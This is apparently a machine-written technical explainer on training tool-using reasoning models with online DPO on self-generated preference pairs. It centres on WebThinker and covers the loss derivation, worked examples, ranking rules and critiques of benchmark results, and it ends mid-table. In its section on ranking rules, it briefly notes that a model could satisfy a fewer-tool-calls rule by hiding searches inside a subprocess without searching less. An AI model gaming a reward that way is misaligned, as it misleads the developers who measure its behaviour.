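# Training reasoning models to use tools with self-generated preference pairs and online DPO

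## Tool calls, trajectories and direct preference optimisation

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. Its information comes from its training, so it lacks current facts such as this morning's exchange rate, and it makes mistakes in long calculations that a pocket calculator gets right. Developers therefore connect reasoning models to outside programs such as search engines and code interpreters. The model makes a tool call by writing a request in an agreed format. The outside program acts on the request and returns text, the tool output, which is added to the model's context (the text from which it produces its next token).

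A model with access to tools may still use them badly, by looking up things it already knows, guessing at things it should look up, or writing useless search queries. One remedy is to have the model attempt each question several times, rank the attempts by whether the answer was correct and how efficiently the model used its tools, and then train it to favour the better attempts over the worse ones. This training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from comparisons between pairs of texts. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats. *WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known description of the full method, which it applies to a system that searches the web and drafts research reports.

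### What a trajectory contains

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, gives a short example of tool use. A user asks for the fiftieth Fibonacci number, counting from F₀ = 0 and F₁ = 1. The model begins to reason, then writes a simple Python loop to compute the number, between markers that identify it as code to run, and pauses. A controlling program finds the markers, passes the code to an interpreter and adds the result, 12586269025, to the text. The model continues from there, finishes its reasoning and gives the number as its answer.

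A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, with the reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and answer in the order they occurred. The controlling program runs a loop in which it executes the tool call in the model's latest stretch of text, appends the output and returns the text to the model, until a stretch contains no call and the attempt ends. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, trace this loop to ReAct, a 2023 method that cycles through reasoning, acting and observing.

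Real trajectories are longer and sometimes nested. In Li and colleagues' system, a search call starts a subprocess, the Deep Web Explorer, in which the same reasoning model works under different instructions. It runs its own searches, follows links, reasons about what it finds and returns a concise result. The main line of reasoning contains only the search call and this result, not the browsing in between.

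Their formal description of a trajectory is worth having even in a shortened notation, because it shows exactly which parts the model is responsible for:

$$P(\mathcal{R}, y \mid q) = \prod_{t} P(\mathcal{R}_t \mid c_t)\; \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid d_t)$$

Here *q* is the task together with its instructions, ℛ is the reasoning, tool calls included, and *y* is the final output; *t* counts the tokens in each. The letters *c_t* and *d_t* stand for what the model has to go on at a given token. During the reasoning, *c_t* holds the task, the reasoning so far and the output of every tool call that has finished by then. During the final output, *d_t* holds the task, the whole of the reasoning and as much of the output as the model has already written. Each factor is the probability of one token given what came before it. The tool outputs appear only inside *c_t*, to the right of the bar, as something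 the model reads. No factor gives the probability of a tool output, since the model did not write it. (What this means for training is the subject of a later section, on the loss for trajectories with tool outputs.)

The Fibonacci example also illustrates three separate questions about a tool call. The first is whether to call a tool. A model that has memorised the first hundred Fibonacci numbers gains nothing from running code, but one that hasn't will probably guess wrong without it. The second is which tool to call. A search engine might find the number on a web page, but an interpreter is more direct. The third is what arguments to send, which here means what code to run. If the code starts its loop from 1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the interpreter will run it correctly but return 20365011074, which is the number after the right answer in the sequence.

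A program can check the choice of tool and the arguments fairly easily if someone has supplied a reference call. The reward in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depends first on whether the call is well formed and fits the tool's declared format, and then on whether it matches the reference call and leads to the reference answer. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which trains models to operate business software, uses a program that checks nested argument values and the order of the calls.

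Whether to call a tool is harder to check in this way. The right choice depends on what this particular model could have done without the tool, which can't be determined from the text of the call. Comparing two attempts by the same model at the same question, one with the call and one without, gives some evidence, and this is a large part of the appeal of training on pairs. In Lambert's similar division of training methods, imitating good trajectories teaches the format of calls and the selection of tools, preference training over trajectories can improve the choice between calling a tool and answering directly, and reinforcement learning suits long tasks where success shows only at the end. This is a textbook author's rule of thumb and is not backed by an experiment, but it is a sensible place to start.

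### Imitation and reward

Imitation goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects good trajectories, from people or more often from another model, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make them more probable. It is convenient to treat the model as a policy, written π_θ, which is simply the model seen as a probability distribution over what it writes next. For a task *x* and a demonstration *y*, the SFT loss is

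$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with the sum running over the tokens that the model is supposed to learn to write. The loss falls as the demonstrated tokens become more probable.

The SFT loss contains no term for anything except the demonstrated response. Suppose a model searches the web with probability 0.6, answers from memory with probability 0.3 and calls a tool that does not exist with probability 0.1. If the demonstration shows a search, training raises the 0.6, and the combined probability of the other two actions must fall because probabilities sum to one. But the data do not mark the invented tool as worse than the answer from memory, so it may well keep its share of what remains. If the model's habitual mistakes lead it into situations that never arise in the demonstrations, SFT gives it no guidance there. Lambert contrasts this with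 preference training, which gives negative feedback by showing the model which responses to avoid, and which works on whole responses rather than token by token. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports a control experiment in which fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone barely improved on the initial SFT model.

Imitation also teaches unintended habits. *ASTER* (2026) compares several sets of demonstrations used to train models before reinforcement learning with tools. Two of the sets consisted mostly of trajectories with few tool calls. Models trained on these sets drifted towards shallow checking of their own work, and after reinforcement learning they did no better than a model that had skipped the demonstrations.

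SFT is still necessary when a model cannot yet write a valid tool call, because such a model produces no attempts worth comparing. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains a video model to issue several tool calls at once, reinforcement learning straight from the base model failed because its output did not follow the required format, so there was nothing to reward. Li and colleagues used SFT as a precaution when they moved their method from QwQ-32B, their main model, to models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned these models on 7,800 trajectories from the QwQ system before starting preference training.

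Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task has a checkable answer, the score can be just 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and no human has to judge the attempts.

The most common algorithm of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r_i*. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the answer's advantage as (*r_i* − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct answers receive 1 and wrong ones 0, and two out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43,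 so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantage more probable and answers with negative advantage less probable. It limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities, and penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Older methods needed a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score; GRPO uses the group average instead.

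In 2026, developers mostly train tool-using models with SFT on demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, usually GRPO or a relative of it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes also including tool-use trajectories in pretraining, which made the later reinforcement learning more stable and improved its final performance. Lambert adds that several large developers now train separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, then merge them into one.

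DPO is simpler. It still learns from comparisons between a better and a worse attempt, but it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm. The later section on fresh data and reinforcement learning covers how much it gives up in exchange.

### From preferences to a loss

In 2023 the standard way to train on preferences had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, a network that gives text a numerical score, to human comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce text that scored highly. DPO's derivation starts from the same assumptions and shows that one stage is enough.

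The first assumption concerns the comparisons. Let *y_w* be the preferred response to a task *x* and *y_l* the dispreferred one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives every response a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

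Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

The second assumption concerns the goal of training. The policy should earn high scores while staying near a reference policy π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model, typically the model as it stood when preference training began:

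$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over text generated by π. It is zero only if the two policies agree. The number β sets how heavily divergence from π_ref is penalised. The penalty is needed because the score only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximise it without constraint tends to produce bad text that scores well.

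This objective has an exact solution. Since the KL term is itself an average over text from π, the two terms combine into a single average of *r* − β log(π/π_ref). Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\right]$$

Now define a new policy, which takes the reference policy and tilts it towards high scores:

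$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The factor *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the bracket above equals log(π/π\*) − log *Z*(*x*). The average of the first term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The second term does not depend on π, so the best policy is π\*.

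In this formula, β controls how strongly a difference in score changes the odds between two responses. Suppose that one response scores 1 higher than another. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing it over the other by *e*, about 2.7. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, and with β = 5 by only 1.2. The experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* used values from 0.05 to 5, a range over which the effect of the same score difference varies enormously.

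As a recipe the solution is useless as it stands. *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, and nobody can compute it. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This expresses the score in terms of the best policy. Put it into the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two scores counts. Both responses answer the same task, so both carry the same term β log *Z*(*x*), and it cancels. Every quantity left is one a computer can evaluate. Write π_θ for the policy in training, ask that it make the observed preferences as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

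$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio ρ(*y*) is positive if the policy in training is more likely to write *y* than the reference policy is, and negative if it is less likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) still has an implicit reward model, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) serving as the score. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this.

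DPO's assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model suits tool use less well than it suits human taste. Bradley-Terry treats a preference as a noisy comparison of two scores, so the worse response sometimes wins. When a fixed rule ranks correct attempts above incorrect ones, the worse attempt never wins, and the best-fitting score gap is infinite. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, and in practice the gap stops widening because training ends.

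### Beta, the gradient weight and a worked example

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update to the parameters, shows how the loss acts on a single pair. Write r̂(*y*) for β log(π_θ(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)). Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

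The last bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, which provides the negative signal that SFT lacks. The factor in front of it, σ(r̂(*y_l*) − r̂(*y_w*)), is a weight between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the policy ranks the dispreferred response far above the preferred one and near 0 when it ranks the preferred response far above the other, so training concentrates on the pairs the policy still gets wrong.

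The loss for each pair is computed from the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy in training and under the reference policy. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −1,200 under the reference policy and −1,198 under the current one. Its log-ratio is +2, so the current policy is about seven times as likely to write it as the reference policy is. The dispreferred response has gone from −1,500 to −1,503, a log-ratio of −3, so the current policy is about a twentieth as likely to write it. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5), about 0.38.

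Some other cases, all with β = 0.1, give a sense of the scale:

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, dispreferred | Scaled margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The top row is the start of training, when the policy and its reference are the same model. In the row with −4 and −9, the preferred response has become less probable, but the loss is the same as in the worked example because it depends only on the gap between the two values. This can do serious damage, as discussed in the section on how the optimisation fails.

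With β = 1, the log-ratios in the worked example are the same, but the scaled margin is 5 and the gradient weight drops to 0.007, so the pair has little further effect on training. With β = 0.1, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 50 before the weight fell that low. A smaller β therefore lets training move the policy further from its reference before the gradient fades, as the KL penalty would suggest.

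These log-ratios are also sums over every token in a response, so very small changes to individual tokens can add up to a large change in the probability of the whole response. In a response of 2,000 tokens, for example, a log-ratio of +2 averages 0.001 per token, which means each token has become about 0.1% more probable on average.

As Lambert points out, DPO treats every labelled pair the same, no matter how much better the preferred response is. In tool use, a pair with a right and a wrong answer therefore counts no more than a pair of right answers in which one attempt made three searches and the other made four.

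The formula also doesn't depend on where the pairs come from. Offline DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs assembled before training, while online DPO uses pairs generated by the model during training, so they change as the model changes. Li and colleagues used online DPO. They kept the same loss but replaced *y_w* and *y_l* with whole trajectories, ℛ_w and ℛ_l.

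## One full cycle: sampling, ranking, training and sampling again

Li and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They had connected it to their search tools but had not yet trained it to use them. They then ran two rounds of sampling, ranking and training.

### Choosing the questions

Li and colleagues drew about 3,000 questions from five public collections: SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions), NuminaMath (high school to olympiad mathematics), OpenThoughts and NaturalReasoning (reasoning problems, many of them in the sciences), and WebWalkerQA (questions that require browsing through a website). QwQ-32B first attempted every question without tools. The researchers discarded the questions it answered correctly and had it attempt each of the others three times with tools. They do not report how many questions remained.

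The filter saves time, because attempts with tools are slow and the model learns little about searching from questions it can already answer. But it also removes every question the model has just answered correctly without a tool, so the training set contains almost no cases where the right decision is to answer from memory. A few probably remain, since a model that knows an answer can still get it wrong on one attempt.

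*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of filtering. The developers removed questions that their search model could answer without tools, but then trained the model to imitate good trajectories instead of using preference pairs. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) discourages frequent tool use, with pairs in which the preferred attempt makes zero or one tool call and the rejected attempt at the same question makes many. The section on calling tools too often and too seldom covers how these choices affect a model's habits.

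For report writing, Li and colleagues took 1,500 open-ended questions per round from Glaive, a synthetic collection of more than 22 million questions on subjects other than mathematics and programming. Because a report has no answer key, they preferred the better report in each comparison, but they do not explain how they scored report quality for training.

### From three attempts to ranked pairs

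For two attempts at the same question, three rules apply in order:

1. If only one attempt reaches the correct answer, that attempt wins.
2. If both are correct, the one with fewer tool calls wins.
3. If both are correct and made the same number of calls, the shorter one wins, provided that the other is more than γ times as long. Here γ is a fixed number greater than 1.

Two wrong attempts don't form a pair, and neither do two correct ones with the same number of tool calls and similar lengths. Li and colleagues give no value for γ. If it were 1.5, an attempt of 6,000 tokens would beat one of 10,000 but not one of 8,000. They also don't say whether the count of tool calls includes the searches that the Deep Web Explorer makes inside a single search call. If it doesn't, a model could satisfy the second rule by moving its searches into the Deep Web Explorer, without searching any less.

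For example, one question from GAIA, one of the test benchmarks, asks where the US Geological Survey had recorded the fish species made popular by *Finding Nemo* as non-native before 2020, with the answer given as a ZIP code. In the published trajectory, the model searched for the agency's records and found a single sighting, at Fred Howard Park in Florida. It then looked up the park's ZIP code, repeated the first search as a check, and gave the correct answer, 34689.

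Now imagine three attempts at this question. Attempt A makes the first two searches and gives the right answer. Attempt B also gets it right but makes five searches along the way. Attempt C makes one search, assumes that the park is in St. Petersburg, and gives a ZIP code for that city, which is wrong. The rules produce three pairs:

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct, 2 calls) | C (wrong, 1 call) | Correctness |
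| B (correct, 5 calls) | C (wrong, 1 call) | Correctness |
| A (correct, 2 calls) | B (correct, 5 calls) | Fewer tool calls |

B ranks above C despite making five times as many calls, because the number of calls matters only when both attempts are correct. The printed trajectory, which used its third search as a check, would have ranked below A.

These pairs pull on the model in a way that is easy to work out. At the start of training, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5, so if all three pairs fall in the same update, their contributions simply add up. Writing ∇A for the gradient of A's log-probability, and likewise for B and C, the sum is proportional to

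$$(\nabla A - \nabla C) + (\nabla B - \nabla C) + (\nabla A - \nabla B) = 2\nabla A - 2\nabla C$$

B, the correct but inefficient attempt, is not in the preference pair. The update raises the probability of the efficient correct attempt and lowers that of the wrong one. It does not directly push B's probability either way, but that probability may still shift because B shares wording with the other two attempts and the same model parameters determine the probabilities of all three.

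The mix of pairs depends on how often the model succeeds. If each attempt at a question is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, three attempts make three possible pairings. A question then yields 6*p*(1 − *p*) correctness pairs on average and at most 3*p*² pairs based on tool calls or length. At *p* = 0.2, these averages are 0.96 correctness pairs and at most 0.12 of the other kind, and about half of the questions yield no pairs because all three attempts fail. At *p* = 0.8, a question still yields 0.96 correctness pairs on average, but up to 1.92 of the other kind. As the model's success rate rises, training therefore shifts from mostly teaching correctness to mostly teaching efficiency. Under GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, the model would learn nothing from a question it always gets right, whereas these rules still train it to make fewer calls.

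### Training on the pairs and starting again

Li and colleagues capped sequences at 32,768 tokens when training on the pairs, although the model can write up to 81,920 tokens per attempt. Any attempt over the cap must have been left out of training or cut off before its final answer. Longer attempts are also likely to have more tool calls, so the cap could have changed what the model learned about them. Li and colleagues do not discuss this or give the value of β.

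After the first round, the updated model attempts the questions again. The same rules rank the new attempts, and the new pairs replace the old ones entirely. The reference policy becomes a copy of the updated model. If π₀ is the original model, π₁ the model after one round and π₂ the model after two, then

$$\log \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_0} = \log \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} + \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

and only the first term on the right enters the loss in the second round. All the log-ratios start again from zero. So β restrains how far the model moves within a round, but nothing restrains the total over several rounds.

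The first round trains on attempts by the original model, as offline DPO would, so with two rounds only the second is "online".

### Offline and online scores

Li and colleagues tested their models on four benchmarks. They used 198 science questions from GPQA, written by experts with or working towards doctorates, 103 text-only tasks from GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, 680 questions from WebWalkerQA, and 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic fields. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

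| Version of QwQ-32B | GPQA | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 64.1 | 22.3 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 25.1 |
| Tools, no training | 68.7 | 44.7 | 41.9 | 13.0 | 42.1 |
| Tools, offline DPO | 69.2 | 45.6 | 44.0 | 14.2 | 43.2 |
| Tools, online DPO | 70.7 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 15.8 | 45.4 |

(Their text gives the last mean as 44.9, but their own table has 45.4, which is what the four scores average to.)

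The tools raise scores far more than the training does. Connecting QwQ-32B to the search system raises its mean score by 17 points, and online DPO adds another 3.3. Without the Deep Web Explorer, the trained model's mean falls to 38.3, well below that of the untrained system with it. The gains for smaller models also can't be credited to DPO alone. The 7-billion-parameter version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on its unaided GAIA score by 174%, but that figure combines the effects of the tools, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

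The gap between online and offline DPO is smaller still. On GAIA, online DPO answers 50 questions correctly and offline DPO answers 47. Online DPO also leads by three questions on GPQA and by 17 and 8 on the two larger benchmarks, for a total of 31 out of 1,481. If the answers were independent draws, the standard error of this difference would be about 25 questions, so the lead is weak evidence that online DPO is better. Online DPO leads the untrained system by 53 questions, a little more than two standard errors, which is decent evidence that the training as a whole helped.

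These rough calculations probably overstate the differences due to chance, since all the versions answered the same questions. The three versions with tools also rank in the same order on every benchmark. But each score comes from a single trained model, and training again with different random choices would have given a somewhat different score. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of that variation is unknown.

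An even bigger problem is that the paper gives the offline version's scores but not its number of pairs, training steps or passes over the data. If the offline version was just the first round, the online version had roughly twice as much training, and a second pass over the old pairs might have helped as much as new ones. A fair test would have given both versions the same number of pairs and updates. As it is, the ablation shows that two rounds did better than the offline version but gives little evidence of why.

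Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer. When the evaluation program couldn't find a final answer in the output, it passed the last five lines to the judge. Using a model as the judge is a sensible way to handle answers that differ only in format, and any bias should affect all the versions similarly. But two of the versions differ by only three questions on GAIA, so a couple of misjudged answers would be enough to affect that comparison.

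The gains are also uneven. After online DPO, the system gave 53 more correct answers than the untrained system, and WebWalkerQA accounts for 31 of them. It is also the only benchmark whose question collection supplied training data, from a separate "Silver" set of 13,600 questions. Questions that the benchmark rates as easy make up less than a quarter of the test but account for 18 of the 31 extra correct answers. On the hard questions, the score rose from 39.2 to 40.4, a gain of three correct answers out of 240. The training may therefore have made the model more reliable at short website searches without making it much better at long ones.

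Training hardly changed the quality of the reports, whose average score over 30 questions rose from 8.0 to 8.1 out of 10. Li and colleagues conclude that the untrained system was already very good at this task. The scoring may also partly explain the small gain. The two language models that graded the reports were told not to go above 8 without substantial reasons, which made it hard for reports already at 8 to score higher.

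All these scores are from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of them. Even at the time, OpenAI's commercial product Deep Research scored 67.4 on GAIA and 26.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. The table is useful for comparing versions of one model, but not for judging what current models can do.

### How later systems changed the recipe

*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It ranks several attempts in almost the same order, taking a correct attempt with the fewest searches and breaking ties by the length of its list of queries, but it uses the best attempt differently. After a stage of GRPO, it shows the queries from that attempt to a frozen copy of the model as a hint, then trains the model to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the hint. After three such cycles, an average of 44.0% of a 3-billion-parameter model's answers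 exactly matched the reference across seven question-answering benchmarks.

Liang and colleagues then varied one choice at a time, keeping the questions and the number of cycles the same. Picking a random correct attempt instead of the most efficient one gave 0.435, and picking the longest gave 0.431. Reusing the first cycle's attempts in later cycles gave 0.430. These results support both preferring efficient attempts and refreshing the data, though they come from a different training method.

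The differences are small, and one of the seven benchmarks has only 125 questions, so chance could move the average by half a point or more. The result is more reliable on the three benchmarks of simpler questions, which have about 29,000 questions in total. On these, the full method scored 0.520, compared with 0.510 with the longest attempts and 0.511 with the reused ones.

Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) kept DPO but changed the ranking. In *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, they broke ties in favour of more searches, the reverse of WebThinker's rule. Their model wrote 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored them for clarity, insight and, where possible, factual accuracy. They paired the best answer to a question with the worst and trained for a single round on 983 pairs. The average number of searches rose from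 1.03 to 1.20, clarity from 6.71 to 8.18 and insight from 6.52 to 7.50, while factual accuracy barely changed.

DPO on a model's own attempts can raise a judge's scores for long answers, even though it barely improved the reports in WebThinker. However, Yamada and colleagues evaluated the trained model with the same scoring procedure that had produced the training pairs, so some of the improvement may reflect o3-mini's scoring biases. The share of answers with badly formatted citations rose from 6% to 9%.

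*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) drops the efficiency rules and ranks the research model's own trajectories by whether the final answer is correct, with no requirements on how the model reached it. It also adds an SFT loss on the preferred trajectories, so the model learns to imitate them as well as to distinguish them from the rejected ones.

In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) also runs the full loop, from a model's own attempts through DPO to redeployment. The model has 9 billion parameters and handles simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight booking. Each preference pair compares single actions at the point where a successful and a failed attempt diverge, rather than whole trajectories. A planning aid first raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and DPO on 161 pairs then raised it to 0.355.

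That gain is modest, and the test overstates it because Tang trained and tested on the same 375 tasks and tried 16 configurations of DPO. The gain was concentrated in the airline and retail tasks, where results improved on 40 tasks and got worse on 25.

*OffSeeker* (2026) questions whether the model needs to keep making new attempts. Its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT and then DPO on pairs prepared in advance, with no online reinforcement learning. It scored 13.8 on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, matching or beating some models trained with online reinforcement learning. The compared models differ in training data as well as method, so the result shows that a small model can perform well with offline pairs, but it doesn't rule out that fresh pairs would have improved it further.

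*Thomson* (2026) uses DPO on preference pairs only to familiarise its model with its research tools before reinforcement learning. The model did not itself write the passages leading up to each comparison.

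## Deciding which of two trajectories used tools better

DPO learns only which trajectory in a pair is better, so the ranking rule in effect defines good tool use for the model. Different rules can rank the same attempts differently. In the *Finding Nemo* example, attempt A is correct after two searches, B is correct after five, and C is wrong after one. A rule based only on correctness ties A and B above C. A rule that favours only fewer calls puts C first. A rule that favours confident text might also put C first, if the model gave its wrong guess a high probability.

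### Correct answers and fewer calls

The simplest method is to prefer the trajectory with the correct answer. *Tool-Star* (2025), which trains models to combine a search engine with a code interpreter, nearly does this. Its reward gives −1 to a trajectory with a badly formatted call, 0 to a wrong answer, and the accuracy score to a right answer, plus 0.1 if the trajectory used both tools. For the DPO stage, trajectories that score at least 1 are preferred and the rest are dispreferred. A fully correct trajectory scores 1 without the bonus, so the bonus can't change its label, and training on these pairs mostly rewards correct answers in the right format.

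This definition carries almost no information about tool use, so B's three extra searches don't count against it. WebThinker uses the number of calls to break ties between correct attempts, while *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tests a reinforcement learning reward that subtracts a penalty for each call. A correct answer earns 1, minus 0.05 for each call up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer earns −1, so a correct attempt with 16 calls still scores 0.2.

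A penalty for each call still allows the model to trade accuracy for fewer calls. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with four calls each, for an average reward of 0.44. With three calls each, it would earn a higher average reward as long as its accuracy stayed above about 78%. In the experiment, the penalty reduced the number of calls while accuracy stayed comparable.

Preferring the attempt with fewer calls also sets a standard that changes during training. *CARE-PO* (2026) criticises a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the fewest calls in any correct attempt from the same group, because this minimum drifts as the model changes. Preference pairs have the same problem. An attempt with three searches might beat one with five in the first round and lose to one with two in the next. This can happen whether or not the third search was useful, because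 the rule includes no estimate of how many searches the question needs.

### Low entropy

Entropy offers a way to judge calls without counting them. It measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. At position *i*, it is

$$H(i) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<i})\, \log P(v \mid y_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so entropy needs no answer key and no judge.

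Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, use entropy in Tool-Light, a method for training models to call tools neither too often nor too rarely. They first had Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search, answer each question from several datasets ten times. For each question, they separated the attempts with more tool calls from those with fewer, and plotted the average entropy at each step. Entropy rose after a tool output, then fluctuated, and dropped sharply before the next call. Attempts with low entropy tended to have fewer calls, and the difference grew as the reasoning went on.

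This connects low entropy with few calls, but not with useful ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, looked for a connection between entropy and useful calls. They had a language model judge individual calls made by two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, then compared the average entropy of the reasoning just before each call with that of the reasoning just after its output. After good calls, entropy fell by about 0.025 in the Qwen model and 0.024 in the Llama model. After bad calls, it rose by 0.019 and 0.011. There were exceptions, such as the Llama model's good search calls, after which entropy rose very slightly.

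Even if falling entropy marks a good call, the way a developer rewards it can make a model call tools more or less often. Li, Wang and colleagues tried two rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One multiplied the answer's score by the share of calls that lowered entropy, so the model could raise its reward by dropping a doubtful call. The other gave extra credit for every call that lowered entropy. Over five benchmarks, the model trained with the share-based reward averaged 1.64 calls and 37.8% accuracy, while the model trained with the per-call bonus averaged 3.99 calls and 42.4%. Ordinary GRPO gave 1.97 calls and 38.9%.

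Low entropy also isn't evidence that an answer is right. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured entropy in Qwen and Gemma models working on three hard benchmarks. Entropy often fell after a tool output whether the final answer was right or wrong, and some long, incorrect attempts had low average entropy. A model that misreads a search result may carry on confidently. Entropy is a reasonable way to choose between attempts already known to be correct, which is how Tool-Light uses it, but a poor replacement for checking the answer.

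### How Tool-Light makes its pairs

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Tool-Star's demonstrations. As in WebThinker, they kept only the training questions that the original model got wrong without tools. The fine-tuned model then attempted these questions with a search engine and a code interpreter.

The method generates some attempts independently from start to finish and others by branching. To branch, the model first writes one full attempt, which the method divides into steps. Each step runs from the start, or from a tool output, to the next tool call or the final answer. For each step, the method averages the entropy over the first 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens and keeps the highest average. The model then writes several new continuations from the steps with the highest values.

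Where entropy is high, the model could easily have written something else, so the new continuations are likely to differ from the original. Branching also saves computation, because a branch that starts halfway through an attempt takes about half as much as a new attempt. Chen and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a ratio of 13 to 7, apparently with independent attempts as the larger share. In their tests, a larger share of independent attempts raised both accuracy and the number of tool calls.

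They scored each answer by F1, which measures how far its words overlap with those of the reference answer. An attempt counted as correct only with a perfect score of 1 and as incorrect only with a score of 0. They then trained in two stages, with different rules for choosing pairs:

| Stage and type of attempt or question | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
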